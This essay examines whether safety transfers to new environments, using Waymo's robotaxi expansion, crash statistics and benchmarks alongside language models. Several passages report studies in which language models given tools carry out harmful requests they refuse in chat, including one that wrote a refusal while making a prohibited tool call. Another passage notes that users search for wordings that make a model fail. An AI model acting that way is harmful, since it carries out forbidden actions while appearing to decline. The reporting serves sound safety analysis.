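# Does safety learned in one environment carry over to new ones? Evidence from robotaxis and language models

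## What it means for safety to carry over

Safety transfer means that a system that behaves safely in the setting where it was trained and tested also behaves safely in a new one. Companies that run driverless taxis have to consider whether this will happen each time they open in a new city, as do companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, each time a customer gives a model a new kind of work.

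The evidence from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, is mixed. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of five metropolitan areas, far below the estimated rate for human drivers on comparable roads. But in Austin, one of the five, the school district documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars failed to stop, or to stay stopped, for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Both facts bear on whether Waymo's safety carried over to Austin, and weighing them requires specifying which kind of safety is meant and where it was supposed to come from.

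### The basic terms

An environment is the mix of situations a system encounters. For a car it is a city, with its roads, weather and driving customs, and for a language model it is a kind of use, such as chat in English or work with software tools. The home setting is the environment the system's safety record comes from, and the new setting is the one somebody wants to extend its use to. For example, Phoenix, where Waymo has driven 92 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car), might be the home setting for a judgement about Atlanta, where it has driven fewer than 9 million. If a language model has a good record in customer-service chat and its owner proposes to give it access to the company's files, the chat is the home setting and work with the files is the new one.

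An environment's distribution is how often each kind of situation occurs in it. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models outside their training conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use "distribution shift" for any difference between the training distribution and the one a model meets afterwards. A vision system trained on daytime images undergoes a distribution shift when it runs at night, as does a language model trained on short English chats when it handles day-long sessions in Swahili.

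Memorization means performing well on cases because they, or near copies of them, were in the training data. A car may take an awkward junction smoothly because its training logs include thousands of passes through it, and a language model may refuse a well-known harmful request because it was trained on almost the same wording. Generalization means performing well on cases unlike those in the training data, such as a junction with a new shape or the same harmful request buried in a spreadsheet. Both can produce the same score on familiar cases, so even a long safety record in the original environment is not enough to tell them apart.

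Testing a driving policy (the part of the software that chooses the car's movements) in a new setting can show whether it learned a general rule or memorized a local one. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, and then ran it in a simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 on a measure of realistic driving, against 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. A policy that had memorized "keep right" would have scored far lower, so this one had learned to follow the direction of the lane. The simulator supplied the lane geometry, so the result doesn't show how well a car would do if it had to rely on cameras and imperfect maps.

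Transfer is the degree to which behaviour learned in the home setting holds in a new one. Zero-shot transfer is transfer without any training or adjustment on data from the new setting. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a policy that had learned by imitating drivers in Boston reached its destination in 42% of simulated Singapore scenarios zero-shot, and in over 90% after practising in simulation on Singapore's map. Readers of a company's results from a new city therefore need to know whether the system was first trained or adjusted on data from that city.

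Giving a language model tools without retraining it is a zero-shot test of whether its safety carries over. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models from five families on harmful requests, presenting each request once as plain chat and twice in versions where the model could act through tools. The models refused 44–76% of the chat versions but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools.

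### How the environment can change

Write *x* for a situation and *y* for the right response to it. An environment then has two parts: p(x), how often each situation occurs, and p(y|x), which response is right when it does. The most benign change leaves every situation familiar and alters only the proportions. A car that has driven in some rain moves to a city where it rains every week; a model that has seen a little Portuguese gets a Brazilian customer base. If situation *d* makes up a share q_d of the environment and the system fails in it at rate r_d, the overall failure rate is

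R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃ + …

and R can rise steeply although no r has moved. Suppose a car fails once in a million ordinary situations and once in a thousand construction zones. With construction zones at 0.1% of all situations, it fails about 2 times per million. In a city where they make up 1%, it fails about 11 times per million, and nothing about the car is different. A home average can hide a weakness in this way for years. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, though its training data covered both regions.

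Situations that the system has never encountered pose a harder problem, because r is unknown for them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign. For a language model, it might be a tool whose outputs resemble nothing in its training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states the problem formally. Outside the range of inputs that the training distribution covers, the data do not determine p(y|x), so they cannot be used to estimate how far the right response has moved. Generalization may still succeed if the new situation resembles old ones in the respects that matter, but that is an assumption, and more home data of the same sort will not test it.

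The third possibility is that the situation looks familiar but the right response has changed. Wang and colleagues show a driving policy from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, operating in a simulated Boston. It keeps left there too, and within four seconds one of its cars collides head-on with another. Similarly, a request to a language model can be harmless in chat but harmful when the model can act. Asked for the command that erases a disk, a chatbot produces text found in any manual, while the same model with access to a company's server may erase the disk. This shift deserves the most suspicion of the three because experience in the original environment now reinforces the wrong response. Another million miles in Singapore would only have strengthened the habit of keeping left, which caused the crash in Boston.

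How clearly a new situation can be distinguished from a changed response depends on what the system can observe. If its inputs include the direction of each lane, or the list of available tools, then "left-hand lane in Boston" and "left-hand lane in Singapore" are different situations, and one rule can cover both. Wu and colleagues' policy handled the switch this way. Real moves also tend to mix all three kinds of change. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain among the shifts in p(x), since vehicles, weather and road layout differ, but British traffic keeps left, so some correct responses differ too.

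### What exactly is supposed to carry over

When Waymo announced an earlier batch of its figures, it wrote that "the operating environment changed substantially, but the safety performance remained robust." This could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

Safety carrying over could mean that the absolute failure rate stays the same, as it nearly did between Los Angeles and Atlanta, at 0.86 and 0.81 injury crashes per million miles. It could also mean that the cars keep the same advantage over the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. That benchmark is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.44 in Atlanta, so the cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 87% fewer in Atlanta. A passenger choosing whether to get in should care mostly about the absolute rate, while a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace human-driven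 trips should care about the advantage. Waymo's evidence for robustness in Atlanta was its advantage over the benchmark, which can grow merely because the local human drivers are worse.

Compliance with a particular rule is a separate claim, and crash rates are a poor guide to it because a car that passes a stopped school bus, for example, usually hits nobody. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo lists 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on a later recall of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Such rules exist for situations that are too rare to noticeably affect average crash rates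 but have grave consequences when they go wrong.

The same confusion arises easily with language models. A model may comply with harmful requests at the same low rate in two kinds of use, and it may do better in both than its predecessor or a person in the same job. Neither result proves that it will never send a customer's password to a stranger.

### Where safe behaviour comes from

Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a chain that senses, understands, decides and acts. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects such as cars and pedestrians, planning software predicts what they will do and picks a course, and controllers carry it out. The planning software can learn by imitating recorded human driving, by trial and error in simulation, or by both. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the program earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost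 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A driverless car's safety depends on its operational design domain as well as on learning. This domain is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which the developer has designed the car to drive itself. Safety claims hold only inside the domain, so an operator can exclude situations its cars handle badly.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it general ability, including the ability to produce harmful material. In safety tuning, developers then train it on examples of acceptable answers and refusals, and reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer, until it turns down harmful requests and behaves acceptably on the rest. Most of this training has concerned what the model writes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues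 that existing methods largely supervise the final response, whereas in an agentic setting, where a model takes actions with tools over many steps, the damage happens before that response, when the model opens a file or enters a credential. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded cases in which a model wrote a refusal while also making a prohibited tool call.

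### The model and the operation around it

A robotaxi's safety record depends not only on its driving software but also on detailed maps, local tuning, limits on where and when it drives, and remote staff who answer its queries. Any of these other parts can succeed or fail in a new city independently of the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Although one can fault the software for needing to ask, it stopped correctly, and the wrong answer came from a person.

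A robotaxi operator can also compensate for the model's weaknesses by changing how it runs the fleet. NHTSA recorded two examples from Waymo. When the company found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while a software remedy was still in development. After cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving as an interim measure. Steps like these can improve a fleet's crash rate without changing what the model has learned. They are good ways to protect the public, but they make the fleet's record weaker evidence about the model.

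Software updates also make it harder to tell whether safety has carried over. Waymo says the original school-bus fault appeared only with an August 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. A failure in a new city may therefore be a new fault in the software rather than a failure of old behaviour to transfer. Miles driven on an earlier version are also weaker evidence of the current version's safety than the total mileage suggests.

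Language models also have an operation around them, including filters that screen requests and answers, limits on which tools the model may call, and a person who approves risky steps. A business that builds a model with a good safety record into its own product may get only the model, without the filters and reviewers that were in place when the original company earned that record.

### How far the comparison goes

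Robotaxis and language models are comparable because both learn from a limited sample of situations, build a safety record under particular conditions, and are then used under others. Robotaxi safety can be measured per mile because operators know how far their cars have driven. Crashes are physical events, and federal rules require operators to report every one in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys. Language-model evaluation mostly lacks a sound denominator because there is no agreed unit of exposure. A conversation may last one line or a whole working day, and whether an answer was harmful is often a matter of judgement.

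The comparison is weakest where people are trying to cause the failure. Road users mostly want to avoid a crash, so the shares q in the formula above depend on weather, traffic and street layout. Some users of a language model search for the situation with the highest r and then put the model in it repeatedly. Once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it the same day. The average failure rate in normal use is therefore little reassurance against such users, and the relevant figure is closer to the highest r that a determined person can find. Safe robotaxi miles in a new city, however many, are not evidence about that figure. We can still learn from robotaxis how transfer fails, which is through changed proportions, unfamiliar situations, and rules that a good average hides.

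Language models are easier to study than cars in one respect, because a researcher can give the same model an identical request in two settings and change nothing else. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) ran three safety benchmarks, with and without tools, on models that take images as well as text, and found that the models refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. Nobody can replay one pedestrian's crossing in both Phoenix and Atlanta, so the nearest equivalent for cars is simulation, which usually leaves out the cameras and simplifies the vehicle's physics.

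## How a driverless car is prepared for a new city

Waymo has often spent eight months or more in a city before offering driverless rides to the public there. During that time, its staff drive the streets manually, monitor the software as it drives, correct its mistakes and ride in the driverless cars themselves. The safety record that follows therefore shows how the software performs after this preparation.

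### From the first drive to the first public rider

Preparation begins with human specialists manually driving a small fleet that is closed to the public. These drives supply detail for Waymo's maps and, according to the company, give the software context about the place. McCracken reports in *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities* that even single intersections can have oddities that Waymo must map individually. Waymo still takes this step despite its long experience elsewhere. In August 2026 it was about to start in Munich by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Because people are driving at this stage, the software cannot fail, and only a legal bar or a decision that the roads are unsuitable would end the attempt.

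Next, the software drives while a specialist sits ready to take over, reports on the ride, and flags anything peculiar to the area. A launch can stall at this stage for reasons unrelated to driving. In late 2025, Waymo had been testing in Washington, D.C. for months, always with safety drivers, because local law offered no clear route to a driverless service, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states*.

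Waymo then compares the software's local driving with what its post *Safe, Routine, Ready* calls "a proven baseline". A shortfall would delay the launch, and where it occurs shows engineers what is unusual about the city. The post doesn't list the measures in the baseline or give the margin that counts as a pass. When engineers find a weakness, they adjust the software for the local peculiarity. Waymo (2022) gave snow in New York and human-like mannequins in Los Angeles as examples. After such an adjustment, the result is no longer zero-shot transfer. The changes also carry over to the home setting. For instance, rain testing in Miami helped Waymo start driverless service in wet weather in California and Phoenix.

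Alongside the road tests, engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city to measure how well it generalizes. They can also replay encounters from the road, alter the details to make them harder (a technique called fuzzing), and rehearse extremely rare ones. Waymo was already simulating 10 million miles a day in 2018 (Waymo, 2018). A release must pass a formal review before it drives public roads with nobody at the wheel, and poor results on these scenarios count against the launch.

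The first passengers to ride without a driver in a new city are company employees. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless trips in the city began with employees on 8 July 2026. These trips show whether the cars can finish a trip without getting stuck and needing rescue, which supervised driving can only suggest.

Waymo then invites members of the public in batches. Nearly 10,000 Miami residents had signed up when the first invitations went out in January 2026, and the service area covered 60 square miles (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo expands fully autonomous offering to Miami*). Invited riders want to travel to places and at times that employees may not have tried, while the company still controls how fast the mileage grows.

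Preparation continues after a service opens to everyone. Waymo opened its Dallas service to the public on 4 August 2026, after nearly 150,000 invited riders had used it, but driverless testing on the city's freeways had yet to begin (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Waymo or a regulator can still suspend service after the opening. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

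### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal review's twelve criteria for the first time. All nine authors work for Waymo. Industry standards and regulators define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that any remaining risk is acceptable. Each review covers one configuration of vehicle, hardware and software for one planned deployment.

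Much of the review depends on the context, which covers the target locations, the vehicle, the operational design domain and the size of the deployment. Eight of the criteria refer to context, so Waymo has to judge them again when it adds a city. The criterion on traffic rules belongs with them because traffic law differs between states.

| Criterion | What Waymo asks | Afresh for each location? |
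|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Have engineers traced the hazards that come from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target? | Yes |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily could an attacker break in, and how much harm could follow? | No |
| 3. Verification and validation | Does the system pass a measurable check for each safety requirement, and how risky are the gaps? | Yes |
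| 4. Collision avoidance testing | When another road user creates a dangerous situation, how does the car do against a reference model, such as an attentive, unimpaired human? | No |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | How do predicted crashes per million miles, at each level of severity, compare with a human benchmark? | Yes |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often will cars stop improperly, crawl or strand themselves, and whom will they delay? | Yes |
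| 7. Rules of the road | Have staff turned the applicable traffic laws into testable requirements, and does the car meet its targets on them? | Yes, where the law differs |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | How does the car behave close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? | Yes |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Do tests cover the foreseeable situations that could injure someone badly, and how often do new ones turn up? | Yes |
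| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Assuming the worst plausible outcome of each known bug, has Waymo dealt with it? | Yes |
| 11. Risk management | Where the car's behaviour falls short of what Waymo intended, has it reviewed and approved every risk above "very low"? | Yes |
| 12. Field safety | Does monitoring catch new dangers on the road fast enough to suspend service if necessary? | No, it runs continuously |

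Even for the criteria that Waymo must reassess, reviewers combine tests of the new configuration with data from earlier deployments that they consider still relevant. A prediction for Tampa can therefore draw on miles driven in Phoenix. Using those miles assumes that some of the safety shown in Phoenix carries over to Tampa, which a good record in Tampa might later seem to prove. Favarò and colleagues treat the review as a forecast, which the company checks against what happens after launch.

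Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a city passed easily or barely. Reviewers weigh the twelve criteria together, and none formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues call the result a qualitative judgement, but they note that a single event can block a deployment or restrict one already running, and that both have happened.

### Who decides

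Three groups at Waymo share the decision. Each assessment method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and makes the final decision on the release. A separate team documents and challenges the process, but its members also work for Waymo. Where a state requires outside approval, Waymo must obtain that too. It received its final approval in San Diego in August 2026, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026).

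The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the release to the fleet in phases, cap the fleet's total mileage and decide how many of those miles each city gets. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities whose rainfall is within the approved range. If one is wetter and less predictable, the risk there differs, and the board can allot the miles accordingly. This is sensible risk management, but it makes the fleet-wide record harder to interpret, because a disproportionate share of the miles may come from places where Waymo was already confident.

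### How long each city took

Waymo's timetable roughly indicates how much work a new city requires. In the table, "testing" means driving with a person at the wheel, and a dash marks an uncertain date. The dates for the five Texas and Florida cities that Waymo announced together in November 2025 come mainly from McCracken, who writes that supervised driving began in most of them in late May. Electrek reported the start of driverless trips in Nashville, and Waymo announced the October 2026 openings.

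| City | First testing | First driverless trips | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | by 2017 | late 2017 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | 2009 | March 2022, for staff | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | – | – | November 2024 |
| Austin | by 2015 | 2015, one demonstration ride | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | – | – | June 2025 |
| Miami | about May 2025, after earlier rain tests | November 2025 | April 2026 |
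| Orlando | about May 2025 | late 2025 | April 2026 |
| Nashville | by November 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Dallas | about May 2025 | late 2025 | August 2026 |
| Houston | about May 2025 | late 2025 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | about May 2025 | late 2025 | October 2026 |
| San Diego | by November 2025 | July–August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tampa | – | July–August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Las Vegas | by November 2025 | July 2026 | invited riders only, from September 2026 |
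| Denver | by November 2025 | July–August 2026 | invited riders only, from September 2026 |

The time between the first driverless trips and opening the service to everyone fell from nearly three years in Phoenix to 27 months in San Francisco, five months in Miami and two or three months in San Diego. Tampa was not among the 24 cities that McCracken listed in November 2025 as open or under way, yet anyone there could hail a driverless car 11 months later.

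### Does each city take less work than the last?

Waymo has long said that safety learned in one city carries over to others. In 2022 it predicted that it would deploy "even faster" in every new territory, and it now describes local nuances as "becoming fewer with every city". Its strongest statement comes from Franklin Trujillo, who leads expansion into new cities. He says that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining for each locale, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star in August 2026.

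A plausible reason for this is that a new city changes how often situations occur but leaves the fundamentals much the same, as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued in remarks summarized by Scale AI, a data company. Crowds of pedestrians are common in San Francisco and rare in much of Phoenix, but Phoenix has them too, at shopping malls and school zones. In the notation used earlier, Dolgov's claim is that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays mostly the same. If he is right, each city leaves fewer unfamiliar situations for the next, although a change in how often situations occur can still raise the failure rate.

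The timetable supports Waymo's claim only in part. Waymo began driverless trips in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio at about the same time as in Miami but took roughly three to six months longer to open the service to everyone. It also hasn't steadily shortened the supervised stage, which lasted about six months in Miami and at least seven in Las Vegas. One possible reason is the car, as Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) presents those launches as bringing its newest vehicle and next-generation driving system to more riders. Another is regulation. Particle's *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit* reports that Nevada required clearances for both testing and commercial service.

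Calendar time is also a poor measure of preparation. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, and the company raised $16 billion in February 2026. It has a standard playbook for running fleets at dozens of sites and trains partner companies to use it. With more cars and people, a company can drive the same number of test miles in fewer weeks, so a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less preparation.

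State law also affects the order and speed of launches. Understanding AI notes that all five cities Waymo announced in November 2025 are in Texas or Florida, where the rules favour driverless cars. Boston had no clear legal path for robotaxis, and New York required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. The Texas and Florida cities opened quickly partly because nobody there could make Waymo wait. They also have mild winters, and Waymo had less to prepare because it could start in each city with a limited area and without freeways.

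Commercial pressure could also shorten the wait. McCracken notes that Tesla planned robotaxis in Dallas, Houston, Las Vegas, Miami and Phoenix, and that Amazon's Zoox was already giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. If competition led Waymo to accept more risk, faster launches would not show how well its software transfers. It is unclear from the public evidence whether that happened. The Star counts three federal recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, against three in the preceding 22 months, but the fleet has more than quintupled, so there are more chances for faults to appear. A Waymo spokesperson says the rate of unusual incidents is falling.

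A short preparation is also less likely to uncover rare problems. Suppose a local peculiarity turns up on average once every 500,000 miles and the test fleet drives 200,000 miles before launch. The chance that the fleet never meets it is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If the public service then drives 100,000 miles a week, it will meet the peculiarity about every five weeks. A city can therefore appear to need little adjustment because its difficulties haven't come up yet. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, argues that the cars often fail to recognize a novel situation and so don't ask for help.

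Waymo's software very probably needs less local work in a new city than it did in Phoenix. Waymo would struggle to open so many cities in one year if each required years of engineering, however large its fleet. It is unclear how much less work is needed, because none of the company's statements includes the number of local faults found, the amount of retraining or the supervised miles in each city.

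### Preparation as a confounder

A good safety record in a new city may not be due to the driving model alone. Other factors that could produce the same result are called confounders. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

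The review adds a selection effect. Suppose the unadjusted software would drive well in Orlando and badly in Denver. Waymo would discover this during supervised driving, then fix the software, restrict where and when it drives, or delay the launch. By the time the public could ride, the two cities might have similar crash rates, although the model had transferred well only to Orlando. A good preparation process should therefore produce similar records across cities even if the model's zero-shot transfer were uneven.

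A good record in a new city thus shows that the model and this preparation together transfer. That is enough evidence for a mayor whose city Waymo proposes to enter after the same preparation, provided the city resembles the earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence for an operator who wants to run the same software on unfamiliar streets without supervised driving or local adjustment.

Waymo could measure zero-shot transfer more directly. When its engineers first run an existing release in the virtual replica of a new city, nobody has yet adjusted the software to local conditions, so the score is close to a zero-shot result, although the replica itself depends on knowledge of the city's streets. A second measure, with real sensors and traffic, would be how often specialists have to take over in the first weeks of supervised driving. If Trujillo is right, both measures should improve from one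 city to the next. Publishing them would let outsiders check his claim before public rides begin.

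## Comparing crash rates in old and new cities

Waymo reports similar injury-crash rates in five cities, which is fairly good evidence that safety has carried over to the two newest, Austin and Atlanta. But its cars have had only 18 injury crashes in those two cities, and Waymo publishes no comparison for any city where it has started service since late 2025.

### Waymo's figures for five cities

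The table gives figures through June 2026 from Waymo's safety hub, a web page the company updates regularly. An injury crash is one in which anyone inside or outside the Waymo car is reportedly injured, regardless of fault. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates and mileages.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo injury crashes |
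|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 7 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |

Waymo's injury crash rate is 1.7 times as high in its worst city as in its best, while the human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Differences in the benchmark alone can change the percentage reductions. If Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in every city, they would have 66% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix, 73% fewer in Los Angeles, and 90% fewer in San Francisco and Atlanta.

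Even the modest differences among Waymo's own crash rates in the five cities may be due to chance. By a chi-squared test, if all five cities had the same true rate, crash counts would vary at least this much about 19% of the time. Carol Flannagan, who studies crash data at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across locations supports the strength of the conclusions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. She is right, but most of that consistency comes from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo has the most experience.

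Because Atlanta has had only seven crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate is wide, from 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles. The top of that range is far below the Atlanta benchmark of 6.44, so the cars are very probably safer there than human drivers. But it is also two and a half times the fleet's average, so we can't yet tell whether the cars are as safe in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

Waymo's crash rate may not follow the human rate from city to city because its cars avoid most of the crashes that make a city dangerous for people. At human rates, the fleet would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections, but it had 15. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from an expected 169 to 88, and these now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

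In most front-to-rear crashes involving a Waymo, the other vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four, although in a few others the Waymo had stopped in a bad place.

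This makes the injury rate an insensitive measure of transfer. If the car's own mistakes contribute to one injury crash in ten, and those crashes become twice as frequent in a new city, the overall rate rises by only 10%. Seven crashes, or even fifty, are too few to detect a change that small.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) presents the first version of the benchmark for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. All six authors work for Waymo. They divided the number of police-reported crashes in state databases by official estimates of distance driven, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

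Scanlon and colleagues counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so an average driver's risk of being in a crash is almost 1.8 times the figure obtained by counting crashes. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate has to count every vehicle in a crash too. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier studies that counted crashes instead, which made human drivers look safer than they are.

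Scanlon and colleagues next corrected for unreported crashes. The federal road-safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so the researchers divided the recorded number of non-fatal injury crashes by 0.68. This raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers from 1.24 to 1.81 per million miles in Phoenix, from 1.54 to 2.26 in Los Angeles and from 3.98 to 5.82 in San Francisco.

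Without this correction, Waymo's overall advantage in the table above would shrink from 82% to about 74%, and its advantage in Los Angeles from 65% to about 49%. The cars would still do better than human drivers in every city. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary from place to place. If people in Atlanta report more of their injury crashes than people in Phoenix do, the Atlanta benchmark is too high relative to the Phoenix one.

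Lastly, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate λ in each. They then averaged these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles *m* that Waymo drove in it:

benchmark = (m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in quiet districts and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet districts and 20% downtown. Their average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. If Waymo splits its miles evenly between the two areas, its crash rate should be compared with the human average reweighted to the same split, which is 5.0. This reweighting gives both groups the same p(x), at least for location.

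Reweighting raised the injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles, but the effect depends on how far the service has spread. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and at that stage reweighting lowered the benchmark for police-reported crashes. That benchmark rose above the city average only as the cars moved into the busier north-east. A company that starts in an area of a new city with few crashes and compares itself with the citywide average will therefore look safer than it should, at the time when people most want to know whether its safety has carried over.

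Even after these steps, the benchmark does not account for the time of day. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do, so the hub probably understates their advantage in this respect. Using benchmarks matched for time and place, Waymo estimated that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, with 53% of this reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

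Other differences favour robotaxis. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old vehicles, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than an alert person in a new car. Vehicle age seems to matter little. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

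Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside. This could distort comparisons of injury rates between cities, because cars in a new market may be empty more often while demand builds up. Airbag crashes are a useful check, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car is carrying anyone. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle occurred 0.23 to 0.32 times per million miles. These rates were 77–92% below the benchmarks for the five cities, and Atlanta's rate was the lowest.

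Human drivers' injury rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times that in Phoenix, but their airbag deployment rate is only 1.5 times as high. Part of San Francisco's high injury benchmark may therefore reflect minor injuries, or more frequent reporting of them, rather than more violent crashes. If so, the 90% reduction there overstates how much harm the robotaxis prevent compared with Phoenix.

With so many choices to make, an analyst could easily bias the result. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), whose fifteen authors include staff of Waymo, its former rival Cruise, insurers and universities, makes fifteen recommendations for such studies. It cautions against extending a result from minor crashes to severe ones, or from one manufacturer to another. It also recommends matching the human and robotaxi data as closely as possible and, where doubt remains, either showing how the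 result changes under different assumptions or erring towards underestimating the robotaxi's safety. Waymo's charts err in this direction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployment, where they use human figures without a correction for unreported crashes. For injury crashes of any kind, the charts show only the corrected benchmark.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have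 reported such a crash to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate, again excluding freeways, was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The last column below is calculated from the study's separate figures for injury crashes.

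| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Difference, injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −75% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo injury crashes |
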